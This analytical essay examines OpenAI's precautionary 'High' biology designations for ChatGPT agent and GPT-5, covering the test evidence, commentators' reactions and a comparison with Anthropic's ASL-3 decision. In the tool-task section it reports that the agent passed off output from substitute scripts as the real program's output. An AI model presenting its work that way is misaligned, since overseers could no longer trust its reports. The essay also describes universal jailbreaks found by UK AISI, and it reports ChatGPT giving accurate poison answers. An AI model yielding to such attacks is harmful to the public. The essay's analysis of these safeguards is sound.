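# Reactions to OpenAI's precautionary "High" biology designations of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

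## What OpenAI decided in 2025 and on what evidence

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI for the first time launched products that it treated as "High" in biological and chemical capability, the level it reserves for models that could help an amateur make a known biological or chemical weapon. The first was ChatGPT agent, launched on 17 July, which browses the web, runs code and carries out multi-step tasks for its user. The second was GPT-5, a new family of flagship models launched on 7 August, in which OpenAI applied the designation to the "thinking" models. In the documents announcing these designations, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that either product could give an amateur that help.

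Such a step is usually called a precautionary designation, meaning that the developer adopts the safeguards for a capability level without having established that the model has reached it. Anthropic had done something similar in May 2025, when it activated its ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4. How much credit OpenAI deserves depends a good deal on its own rules and on what its tests had found.

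### The rules OpenAI had written for itself

The High level comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for measuring dangerous capabilities and deciding which safeguards they require. OpenAI published the second version, which governed the launches of both ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, on 15 April 2025. Under it, the company tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research. The policy concerns only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company says it set this bar high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size.

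OpenAI rates a model High in biology if it gives a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. "Counterfactual" means compared with what the same person could have done with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so a fact that any search engine would have found then does not count. OpenAI warns that models at this level could make terrorism by non-state groups using known agents more likely and more frequent. The next level, "Critical", is for a model that lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent, or that can run the whole engineering cycle of a biological threat without human intervention.

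When a model reaches High, OpenAI commits to hold it back from release until safeguards against misuse "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and to protect it to a set security standard while it is still in development. At Critical, the company would halt further development until it had worked out adequate protections.

The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, judges which level a model has reached. It reads a Capabilities Report with the test results and, if the model counts as High, a Safeguards Report. It then makes a recommendation, which senior management can accept or reject under the oversight of a board committee. OpenAI promises to publish its test results and reasoning for major launches, and information about the safeguards if a model is beyond High, but reserves the right to redact or summarise.

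OpenAI sets "indicative" scores in advance for its automated tests, but the decision on whether a model has crossed a threshold rests on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including how sound the tests are. After its review, the group can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper research. OpenAI gives these outcomes as examples, and none of them is to treat a model as High without a finding. The closest provision in the framework is a commitment to start work on safeguards once a system looks likely to cross a threshold, before any formal determination. In July 2025 OpenAI went beyond that commitment by taking on all the High obligations at that early point.

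### Six months on the cusp

In February 2025 OpenAI released deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports. OpenAI wrote in its *Deep research system card* (a system card is the report on safety tests and safeguards that a developer publishes with a model) that several biology tests put its models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, and that it expected them to cross that threshold in the near future. It repeated the passage almost unchanged in April in its *o3 and o4-mini system card*. OpenAI compared later models with o3, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering. It had found that o3 could help experts plan the reproduction of a known threat, but it considered the added risk limited because such experts already know the field. The Safety Advisory Group concluded that o3 did not reach High.

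On 18 June, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) warned that the company expected its coming models to reach High, though o3 was still below that level. OpenAI said it would not wait for a biological attack before deciding how much protection was enough. It also acknowledged that its capability assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would get to a weapon, and that they cannot definitively predict misuse. Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, said in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* that he expected "some of the successors" of o3 to reach High. He worried more about amateurs copying what experts already know how to do than about new kinds of weapon, and he set a standard of "near perfection" for catching misuse.

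OpenAI made the first designation a month later. In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company said it did "not have definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but that it had chosen a precautionary approach.

The bar in that sentence looks higher than the one in the framework. The framework requires only that a novice could create a known threat, while the sentence requires that a novice could create severe biological harm, which by OpenAI's definition would mean thousands of casualties. OpenAI presents the two as the same threshold, but a company could have good evidence about the lower bar and none about the higher one.

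OpenAI's stated reason was that small improvements add up. The agent was only a small improvement on models that were "already on the cusp", but several such steps can together take a model past the threshold. This argument addresses a real weakness of comparing each model only with the last. OpenAI ships models often, and each is only a little better than its predecessor. A reviewer who asks at every launch whether the new model is much more dangerous than the previous one will answer no every time, and the company will pass the threshold without anyone noticing when. Applying the designation at some point during this gradual rise avoids the problem.

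The argument doesn't establish how capable a model should be before OpenAI acts. It would have supported the same decision for o3 in April, when OpenAI already said its models were on the cusp of High capability. A plausible practical reason for acting in July is that the protections were closer to ready. OpenAI had written in June that it was trying out early versions on o3 and had improved them a good deal in the process, though it did not give readiness as its reason for the July decision.

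Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, defended the choice publicly in stronger terms than the card. Quoted in Nolan (2025), *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*, he called the risk "very real". He could not say for sure that the model would enable a novice, but he thought releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". He explained that materials are less of an obstacle in biology than in nuclear weapons, so security depends more on the scarcity of knowledge and laboratory skill. An agent without protections, he said, could narrow the knowledge gap.

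OpenAI released GPT-5 three weeks after ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) makes the same admission about evidence but says the model "remains on the cusp".

| Launch (2025) | Where OpenAI placed its models | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Deep research, February | "on the cusp", crossing expected soon | Medium, under the framework's first version |
| o3, April | "on the cusp", crossing expected soon | Below High |
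| ChatGPT agent, 17 July | Small gain over models "already on the cusp" | Treated as High |
| GPT-5 thinking models, 7 August | "remains on the cusp" | Treated as High |

### What OpenAI measured on ChatGPT agent

The agent improved on o3 at finding and combining published information, but at little else. OpenAI mostly tested a "helpful-only" version, which lacks refusal training, so that refusals would not lower the scores. The company regards its results as a lower bound on the model's capability, because better prompting or further training might draw out more. However, browsing can inflate the scores if the model finds the answers online. OpenAI calls this contamination and tries to filter it out.

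SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, supplied the virology set, which has 350 unpublished questions, some with images, about why a laboratory experiment went wrong. The agent scored no higher than earlier models. It beat the average human score of 40%, but so did every other model OpenAI compared, even GPT-4o from 2024. Since a model that old can pass it, the test is not much use for finding the point at which models become dangerous.

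OpenAI gave the agent 108 questions, each asking it to explain in its own words how to fix a serious error planted in a published laboratory procedure. Nineteen scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience answered the same questions. The agent had the best score of any model, but it scored below the median expert (42%) and the experts' consensus answer (54%). Its lead over other models also depends on a correction. In April, OpenAI had reported that a helpful-only o3 with browsing scored 43%, making it the only model above the median expert. By July, the company had removed more contaminated results and lowered o3's score. The correction may well be right, but the agent still scored below the figure OpenAI had published for o3 in April.

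Two other question sets separated the models even less. One is a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people usually learn by doing the work or from someone who has. OpenAI built it with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, and never published it. All the models beat 63%, the score of a PhD scientist at the 80th percentile, but none reached the expert consensus of 80%. In August, o3 still scored highest in OpenAI's results. The other set requires long written answers on the five stages of making a biological threat. Both the agent and o3 scored above 20% at every stage, and OpenAI had noted in April that the test was close to saturation. In AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, Zach Stein-Perlman concluded from the card that the agent performs much like o3 and other earlier models on OpenAI's tests.

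SecureBio's outside assessment gave OpenAI better evidence that something had changed. Eight of its staff tested the helpful-only agent by hand, so the samples were small. From SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, they chose ten questions that o3 always gets right and fifteen that it usually fails. The agent answered the first ten correctly and failed the other fifteen. From a test called World-Class Biology, they chose ten questions that require a thorough literature search because the answer is in a single paper or a particular handful of papers. The agent got 4 of the 10 right, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs.

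This is the clearest gain in the card, but it is narrow. The assessors picked the ten questions because o3 tends to miss them and because they reward searching, so the result shows where the agent has an advantage but not how large that advantage would be across biology. It also rests on only four correct answers. Two further tests did not give a valid comparison because the product changed while SecureBio was testing it. The agent began to reply after about fifteen seconds of reasoning, without its usual long chains of searches, and scored below o3.

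Results on tasks with tools were mixed. The agent wrote near-perfect code for designing DNA fragments and partly succeeded at a simulated task about acquiring a pathogen. When it failed to install a biological design program, it wrote substitute scripts and passed off their output as the program's, as o3 had also done. Two virologists then questioned it for about ten hours. They found its references to obscure papers more accurate than those of earlier models, and they could make a complex request with several parts at once. SecureBio concluded that the agent's ability to retrieve and analyse many sources gave a malicious user some qualitatively new help.

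OpenAI also invited seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity to spend three to five hours each with the helpful-only agent and complete a survey. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10. They judged its knowledge to be near the level of a subject expert, but found it weaker on tasks where it had to act, and it sometimes broke down. They expected it to be most helpful to graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields, who already have laboratory experience and judgment, and thought beginners would still lack practical skills. The agent also gave wrong details that could set back even "semi-experienced actors by months" and cost them thousands of dollars. The experts thought the real threat was a resourceful novice who persists. These findings are informed opinion, with no comparison group or laboratory work.

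A quiz came closest to testing the definition directly. Contractors with a background in science or engineering, but not biology, had an hour to write answers on producing abrin (a plant toxin) or anthrax, once with only search engines and once with the agent as well.

| Quiz | Average score without the agent | Average score with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% ± 4.3 | 50.5% ± 7.9 |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4 | 36.9% ± 9.7 |

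OpenAI sized the trial to detect a difference of 0.6 standard deviations, which it called large, though by the usual convention that lies between medium and large. It then tested whether the true difference exceeded that size, and the p-values of 0.95 and 0.99 count against a difference that large. A smaller benefit is still possible. On abrin, the average score with the agent was almost six points higher, within wide margins of error. The contractors also used a pre-release version of the product with its protections on, so the lack of a clear benefit could come from the model's limits or from its refusals. The trial is therefore mainly evidence about the product as OpenAI meant to sell it. The definition of High concerns what the model could do, and a quiz cannot show whether it could help someone who has to do laboratory work.

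### GPT-5: level with o3, and a different reason

With GPT-5 the case for a gain over o3 nearly vanished. On the protocol questions ChatGPT agent kept the top score and every model stayed below the median expert. OpenAI added a harder test, TroubleshootingBench, for which PhD scientists wrote out 52 procedures that they had used themselves and that are not available online, and then devised three realistic failures for each. GPT-5's main thinking model, which OpenAI calls gpt-5-thinking, came first there, by one percentage point over o3. SecureBio ran its own tests ten times each, and its averages look like this:

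| SecureBio test | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 41.4% | 42.0% | 22.6% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 53.7% | 58.3% | 30.8% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.0% | 49.2% | 32.4% |
| World-Class Biology | 47.6% | 44.1% | not reported |

This table contains evidence both for and against the High designations. The models outscored human experts by a wide margin, even though the experts answered questions matched to their own specialities. But so had o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High. On practical tasks, SecureBio found the helpful-only versions of o3 and gpt-5-thinking about equal. In planning the automation of a DNA assembly procedure for a laboratory robot, for example, gpt-5-thinking scored 0.15, against 0.22 for both o3 and the human baseline.

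The July argument, that small gains add up, applies only if a model provides some gain. In August OpenAI gave another reason, saying it was treating GPT-5 as High "primarily to ensure organizational readiness" for later updates that might be more capable. This is sensible, since protections are more useful if they already work when a stronger model arrives. But it makes the label harder to interpret, because a designation made for readiness gives the public information about OpenAI's preparations and little about the model. OpenAI applied the label only to the thinking models, leaving out gpt-5-main, the faster model that answers most questions. GPT-5 was also the first model treated as High that outside developers could build into their own products.

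Later events fit the readiness argument fairly well. In its 2026 system card *GPT-Rosalind-5.5*, OpenAI treats the new model as High, as it had done with GPT-5.5. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, that later OpenAI model scored about 54% on the Virology Capabilities Test, while the 2025 models scored 41 or 42%. The results in the two 2025 system cards are of little use for judging the models now on sale.

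### Five reactions

Commentators have drawn five main conclusions from this record. Several are compatible, though the first and last are hard to reconcile.

- The designations were responsible. Proof that a model helps novices build weapons may arrive only with an attack, so a company on the cusp should act early, and should say openly that it lacks proof.
- Outsiders cannot check the decision. A group inside the company judged the evidence by "holistic judgment", and the public has only a summary of the report on the safeguards.
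- OpenAI never showed that the safeguards were enough. High obliges the company to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and critics ask what evidence would establish that.
- The label is cheap. OpenAI released both products anyway, and could collect praise for caution while saying that it had no definitive evidence of the danger.
- The models make little difference to the real danger. On this view the hard part of making a biological weapon is bench work, which written questions barely touch, and the experts' own remarks about beginners and costly errors point the same way.

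## The case that the designations were responsible

Biosecurity specialists, independent writers and some of OpenAI's own staff praised the company's decision, mostly for ChatGPT agent.

### Praise from outside the company

Nikki Teran gave the warmest assessment. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, she called OpenAI's approach industry-leading and offered it as a model for other developers. Teran is a senior technical consultant in the biosecurity programme of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers. Her article mentions no tie to OpenAI.

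The design of the safeguards was part of what impressed Teran. OpenAI had worked with biology and security experts to map how someone might misuse the agent, and it concluded that making a weapon would take weeks or months of repeated questions. If that is right, the company doesn't have to catch every dangerous question immediately. It can also look for a pattern over many conversations and close the account before the person has got far. Teran describes a traffic-light system for requests about biology. OpenAI blocks "red" requests, which seek help with weapons and have no legitimate purpose. It reviews "yellow" requests, which could serve science or harm, and usually answers them only in general terms. It normally answers "green" requests, for basic scientific explanations, in full. This approach depends heavily on the estimate of weeks or months, which is OpenAI's own. If someone could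 make a weapon faster, the monitors would have much less time to notice.

Teran listed four practices for other developers to copy:

- classifying a model as High without definitive evidence of the risk;
- publishing a detailed system card and inviting outsiders to attack the product;
- monitoring use after launch and fixing weaknesses quickly;
- consulting government researchers and nonprofits, as OpenAI did at a biodefence summit in July 2025.

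Only the early classification is particular to a precautionary designation. A company could do everything else on the list for any product.

She praised OpenAI's approach but reserved judgment on whether the protections work. She asked how well the traffic lights would hold up against jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals), how OpenAI would vet researchers for its trusted access programme, and how quickly it could detect and stop a malicious user. She wrote that the answers would determine whether the framework can prevent misuse.

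Zvi Mowshowitz, an independent writer on AI, focused more on the timing, arguing that a developer should turn on safeguards when it might need them, without waiting for proof that it does. He also thought OpenAI's decision should change minds about Anthropic's earlier one, because he found it implausible that OpenAI was being paranoid or trying to sell something, as a sceptic could say of Anthropic.

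This argument has some merit. OpenAI sells a mass-market product and has little to gain from frightening ordinary customers, so its warning is harder to attribute to temperament. The argument is weaker against the suspicion that a warning about a product's power also advertises it.

Mowshowitz was exasperated by people who treat precautions as a mistake whenever nothing goes wrong afterwards. He is right about the logic, since a homeowner who buys fire insurance and never has a fire hasn't made a mistake. But he also said that outsiders find it hard to tell how effective OpenAI's efforts are, and he doubted that the same approach would be enough for later models.

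The weekly AI newsletter Transformer was more guarded the day after the launch. Its *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* credited OpenAI for precautions such as sending every prompt about biology for closer scrutiny before the agent answers. But it objected that the public is "relying on the good graces" of AI companies for this protection, and noted that xAI had released Grok 4 a week earlier with no safety information. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) repeated the line about good graces four days later. OpenAI deserves praise only because its precautions were voluntary, and for the same reason the public can't count on the next company, or on OpenAI next time, to take them.

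The newsletter Transformer saw good news in the outside testing of ChatGPT agent. UK AISI, the British government body that tests frontier models, had early access to the agent and found seven "universal" attacks, meaning methods that defeat the protections across many kinds of request. According to Transformer, OpenAI fixed all seven before release, and this was the first time, as far as it knew, that a government body had directly made a model safer. The episode reflects well on the testing, but it also means that the protections still had seven serious flaws when the testing began.

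### OpenAI's own defenders

Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, explained the decision publicly at the launch. She described High as a level for models that could, before any safety controls, significantly lower the barriers to biological misuse, even if the risk is not certain. If that is the test, ChatGPT agent may simply have met it, and OpenAI was following its rules. The system card is worded differently and presents the decision as a step beyond what the evidence required.

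Gu also said that her team had until then analysed capabilities and planned safeguards, but that the safeguards had become an operational requirement for the agent and more capable models after it.

Her colleague Boaz Barak thought a release without safeguards would have been irresponsible. He also answered the main sceptical objection, that models offer only what a search engine could find. In remarks that Nolan quotes, he allowed that this may have been true in 2024 but said it was "definitely not true today".

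The test results support a weaker claim, that the agent reduces the time and skill needed to find published information. Its clearest gain was in searching the literature, and the experts whom OpenAI invited to try it thought it might cut days of research to minutes. That helps someone who doesn't know which papers matter, though less than supplying knowledge that no search could find would.

Gu and Barak have an interest in the company's reputation, but they also know its evidence better than any outsider. The outside specialists who came closest to that evidence also had ties to OpenAI. The company had invited the seven experts, and SecureBio tested both products before release. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes giving its outside assessors access to early versions of GPT-5. SecureBio later thanked OpenAI's Preparedness team for the chance to test GPT-5.6 Sol,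 but the same report included an unflattering result about that model's refusals, so the relationship has not kept all of SecureBio's findings favorable. SecureBio's work on the 2025 models provides evidence about what they could do, which is not the same as endorsing the designation.

### The reasoning as a rule

Behind the arguments of Teran, Mowshowitz and OpenAI's staff lies the ordinary logic of insurance. None of them puts it in symbols, but doing so makes it easier to see what the argument needs. It has four quantities:

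- *p* is the probability that the model has in fact reached the High threshold.
- *L* is the expected harm if it has and the developer does nothing. Most people who could misuse a model never will, so the chance of an attack is already part of *L*.
- *e* is the fraction of that harm that safeguards would prevent.
- *C* is the cost of the safeguards, including staff, computing and the legitimate biologists whom the model turns away.

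Without safeguards, the expected harm is *p* × *L*. With them, it falls to *p* × (1 − *e*) × *L*, but the developer and its users also pay *C*. The safeguards are worth having when the second total is smaller than the first, which simplifies to:

***p* × *e* × *L* > *C***

This condition doesn't require certainty. The probability *p* only has to exceed *C* ÷ (*e* × *L*), which can be low when the possible harm is very large. This is the best reply to the argument that OpenAI's admission about its evidence undermines its decision. Having "no definitive evidence" means that *p* is below 1, but the rule depends only on whether *p* is above the break-even point.

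A worked example needs a figure for *L*. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median specialist put it at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI had matched the best team of experts on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test.

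The difference is 1.2 percentage points. Multiplying it by 100,000 deaths gives 1,200 expected deaths a year, or $12 billion at an assumed $10 million per death.

The remaining numbers are illustrative. Suppose one company's product accounts for a tenth of the added risk, so *L* is $1.2 billion a year. Suppose also that there is a 20% chance the model has reached the threshold, and that safeguards would prevent half the harm and cost $50 million a year. Then *p* × *e* × *L* is 0.2 × 0.5 × $1.2 billion, or $120 million, which exceeds the cost of the safeguards, so the company should act. With the other numbers unchanged, it should act at any probability above about 8%.

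| Illustrative case | *p* | *e* | *L* | *p* × *e* × *L* | *C* | Safeguards worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 20% | 50% | $1.2bn | $120m | $50m | Yes |
| Threshold less likely reached | 5% | 50% | $1.2bn | $30m | $50m | No |
| Weak safeguards | 20% | 10% | $1.2bn | $24m | $50m | No |
| Product carries all the added risk, other inputs low | 5% | 10% | $12bn | $60m | $50m | Yes |

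Small changes in the inputs can reverse the answer, and later evidence moves them in both directions. Most of the specialists didn't expect AI to match top virologists' test scores until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio found that o3 had already done so by April 2025. Waiting for expert opinion to catch up would have taken too long, which favours acting early.

Forecasters made the opposite mistake about laboratory work. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes how forecasters reacted to a trial in which novices attempted real laboratory tasks with and without mid-2025 AI models. Most had expected the models to help far more than they did. After seeing the results, the median forecaster lowered their estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%.

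Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters to imagine a later trial in which novices with AI succeeded five times as often as those without. Their median estimate then rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, an increase of 0.4 percentage points, or a third of the 1.2 used above. Using this smaller increase would cut *L* in the starting case to $400 million and the expected benefit of safeguards to $40 million, just under their assumed cost.

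This means that "better safe than sorry" can't settle the matter without some estimate of the numbers. It doesn't prove that OpenAI should have left the safeguards off, because the $50 million is invented and 100,000 deaths is only the smallest epidemic the forecasters were considering. An epidemic that killed a million people would make *L* ten times larger.

### How much the safeguards prevent

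Under the rule, precautions earn credit in proportion to how well they work, and an early decision to adopt them is not evidence of that. The median specialist in the same forecasting study put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and at 0.4% if a package of protections was also in place. By those estimates, the package would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk above the 0.3% baseline.

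But the package went well beyond what OpenAI did. It required developers to keep their leading models' weights private and guard against jailbreaks, and DNA synthesis companies to screen customers and orders. A single company's filters can't account for the whole effect, and they would be less effective if a determined user could switch to a rival model without similar protections.

Some evidence about *e* for OpenAI itself came a year later, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons, beginning in the summer of 2025. Pearl (2026) summarises the newspaper's report in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, and writes that biology and terrorism experts later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate". OpenAI banned the users but did not tell the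 authorities. It told the newspaper that it refers such cases to law enforcement when it judges the danger credible and real, and that most of the requests were about poisons.

This record is mixed evidence about the safeguards. OpenAI identified the users and cut off their access, which is the later defence that Teran had described. The earlier defence, refusing or blocking the answer, failed in at least some cases. Poisoning one person is a much smaller harm than the mass casualties that the High level concerns, so the failures are weaker evidence about *e* for mass casualties. Neither Pearl nor The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* says whether the answers came from a model that OpenAI treated as High.

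There is also a trade-off between *e* and *C*. According to The Decoder, the *Journal* reported that OpenAI executives told staff the models shouldn't refuse too often, because refusals would get in the way of health researchers. That is a legitimate concern, and the rule accounts for it. SecureBio's 2026 tests of GPT-5.6 Sol show the balance OpenAI had struck by then. The model responded correctly to 99% of safe biology prompts but refused only 66% of high-risk ones, while the best models on the same test refuse over 90%. The 99% figure is reassuring about ordinary questions, but it doesn't measure the harder problem of refusals that impede researchers whose work could be used for good or harm.

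In June 2025, OpenAI's Johannes Heidecke called for "near perfection". According to SiliconANGLE (2025), he said that neither 99% nor "even one in 100,000 performance" would be sufficient. The rule sets a much lower standard. In the starting case above, safeguards that prevented 21% of the harm would be justified. Safeguards can therefore be well worth adding and still be far too weak to make the product safe.

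### Whether to release at all

The rule and Barak's defence both compare releasing a model with safeguards to releasing it without them, and OpenAI does well in that comparison. But the company could also have held the product back. Releasing it is justified only if its benefits exceed the harm that remains after the safeguards, *p* × (1 − *e*) × *L*, plus the cost of the safeguards. In the starting case, the remaining harm is $120 million a year and the safeguards cost $50 million a year, so the product would have to be worth more than $170 million a year to society.

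ChatGPT agent might well have passed that test, since a product with millions of paying users can produce a lot of value and a low *p* would shrink the remaining harm. But neither OpenAI nor the people who praised it made the calculation in public. The company's own sense of whether a release is worthwhile is a poor guide, because it collects much of the benefit while the victims of an attack would mostly be strangers who had no say. This strengthens Transformer's worry about good graces, because a company that weighed only its own costs and revenues would spend too little on protection and release too soon, and the public depends on it to do better.

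In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, OpenAI wrote that its process could lead it to delay a launch, limit who may use a model or turn off certain features, "even if it disappoints users". The precautionary argument doesn't favour a general launch with safeguards over these options, so someone could accept all of it and still think OpenAI should have offered the agent's biology research abilities only to vetted scientists.

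### What the rule implies for o3 and GPT-5

A rule that doesn't require proof leaves open when to start applying it. It would have covered o3 in April about as well as it covered the agent in July, because *p* can't have changed much in between. OpenAI's defenders can answer that *e* had changed, because the company had improved its safeguards. Safeguards that don't yet work well prevent little harm, and a company is entitled to take that into account. This helps explain why OpenAI delayed the designation, but it is an awkward defence of releasing o3, since the weaker safeguards also prevented less of the harm.

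For GPT-5 the rule needs an extra term for the benefit of practice. OpenAI gave readiness for later models as its main reason for the designation, but *p* × *e* × *L* counts only harm from the current model. If running the protections on a weaker model makes them more effective on a stronger one, the designation can make sense even when *p* is too low to justify it alone.

The readiness argument does commit OpenAI to keeping the protections running, and its record on this is mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update* treats the August 2026 versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna as High in biology, a wider application than in 2025, when the company left out GPT-5's faster model. Yet The Decoder, again citing the *Journal*, reports that OpenAI lowered GPT-5's risk rating in the autumn of 2025, while employees were still finding problematic answers. The Decoder gives no reason for the change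 and doesn't say whether OpenAI also removed any safeguards. If it did, it gave up some of the practice in running them that it had given as its reason for the designation.

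## How the decision compares with Anthropic's, and whether other developers followed

Nikki Teran held OpenAI up as a model for the industry, but Anthropic had taken much the same step two months earlier. OpenAI may therefore have joined a norm that another company began. How much that norm matters depends on what each company promised and what other developers did next.

### Anthropic's decision in May 2025

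Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy groups protections into AI Safety Levels. Every Claude model before May 2025 ran under ASL-2, which includes training the model to refuse dangerous requests and guarding its weights (its numerical parameters) against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 protections must withstand sophisticated attackers without state backing. They apply to models that cross the CBRN-3 threshold, named for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) defines this threshold as the ability to "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific or technical education in obtaining, producing or deploying such weapons.

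Anthropic decided to protect its next top model under ASL-3 before it knew how capable the model would be. It had judged its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, far enough below the ASL-3 threshold for ASL-2 to suffice, but had noticed some improvement on proxy tests for biological weapons work. It therefore planned to apply ASL-3 even if it had not yet shown that the new model needed it. Anthropic wanted the protections ready before they became essential, and it expected to need practice in refining them. OpenAI gave almost the same reason for its GPT-5 designation in August.

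The test results for Claude Opus 4 then strengthened the case. The model did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some weapons-related tests, including tasks about acquiring viruses, and some outside testers told Anthropic that its performance was different in kind from that of any model they had tested. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model of the same generation, improved more modestly, and Anthropic left it under ASL-2.

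Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (September 2025) also described trials in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans. People who used the Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors. These trials were better evidence that a model could help an amateur than OpenAI's one-hour quiz, but they tested only written plans, and Anthropic called such trials imperfect proxies for the real thing.

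### Who has to prove what

Anthropic described the deployment of Opus 4 as "precautionary and provisional". A reader commenting on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quoted that phrase and was puzzled about how a model that has reached ASL-3 differs from one the company treats as if it had.

The difference comes from how each company's policy treats uncertainty. Anthropic explained in its announcement that its policy requires the stronger protections both for a model that has reached the threshold and for one that the company has "not yet determined" to be sufficiently far below it. Under OpenAI's framework, the obligations apply only after a finding that the model has crossed the threshold.

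Read strictly, Anthropic's policy already required the step it took, because the company had said it could not rule out the need for ASL-3, which is very close to the condition in the policy. Anthropic still presented the step as voluntary, writing that the policy "allows us to err on the side of caution". OpenAI's step was clearly voluntary, so the company deserves more credit for its choice in July 2025. But Anthropic's rule is the better precedent, because it would have bound the company even if its managers had felt less cautious.

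| | Anthropic: Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | OpenAI: ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 thinking models (July and August 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Clear gains over Sonnet 3.7, after an earlier decision to protect the next top model | Small gains over models "already on the cusp"; for GPT-5, mainly readiness for later models |
| Burden of proof | Protections apply unless Anthropic determines that the model is sufficiently far below the threshold | Obligations follow a finding that the model has crossed the threshold; OpenAI acted without one |
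| Domain | All CBRN weapons in principle; the new classifiers at first covered only biological weapons | Biological and chemical weapons in principle; OpenAI uses biology tests as the indicator for both |
| Misuse safeguards disclosed | Real-time classifiers, later review of conversations, rewards for reporting jailbreaks, watching black markets for jailbreaks, exemptions for vetted customers | Refusal training, a two-stage monitor on all agent traffic, account bans, rewards for reporting jailbreaks, planned access for vetted customers; test scores for the training and monitors |
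| Security claimed, and against whom | More than 100 controls against hacktivists, criminal and terrorist groups, corporate spies and basic insiders; excludes states that target the company and insiders with access to systems that handle the weights | A paragraph listing types of control, with no class of attacker |
| Conditions for reversal | Anthropic may remove or adjust the protections if it concludes that the model has not crossed the threshold | None in OpenAI's statement of the decision |

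OpenAI's and Anthropic's misuse safeguards are similar because both companies, after consulting SecureBio and other specialists, concluded that a weapon maker would need help over many conversations. Both therefore focused more on universal jailbreaks than on single leaked facts.

The two companies differ most on security. Product safeguards don't stop someone who has stolen the weights and can run the model on other computers. Anthropic described several of its controls in detail. Employees who need the weights must give a reason and get a second person's approval, and their permission expires. Anthropic also began to limit how fast data can leave the systems that store the weights, a control it called preliminary. Weights are very large files, so copying them out would take a thief a long time, and the unusual traffic could reveal the theft. Anthropic reported that 5.2% of its employees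 worked on security or related jobs, just above the bottom of the 5–10% range its standard had anticipated.

In its system card for the agent, OpenAI named the same general types of measure, including limits on outgoing data, and said that it invests more in security as its models become more powerful. These statements don't show whether the company thinks it could stop a criminal gang, a terrorist group or only a casual intruder.

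OpenAI reportedly lowered GPT-5's risk rating in the autumn of 2025. If it had said in August what conditions would justify this, outsiders could have asked whether the model met them.

### How commentators ranked the two

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, compared the companies most closely. In July 2025 he judged OpenAI's work on ChatGPT agent "of similar quality" to that of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, though he thought Anthropic was better in other ways, and he ranked all three above every other AI company. He called OpenAI's paragraph on security "vacuous" and wrote in AI Lab Watch that OpenAI had not made clear whether it claimed to meet its own High security standard.

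By late August, Stein-Perlman (2025) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI on misuse. He wrote in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* that OpenAI "and especially Anthropic" had published a reasonable plan and decent evidence that their safeguards were fairly robust. He did not think either had published a full safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe.

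Stein-Perlman criticized Anthropic's security despite its long list of controls. The text of Anthropic's standard excludes employees who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights from the threats it covers. He argued that this exclusion probably applies to many people, and that an outsider who hacks one of them gets the same access. He added that Anthropic had inserted the exclusion shortly before the standard took effect, and he presumed it did so because it could not otherwise have met the standard.

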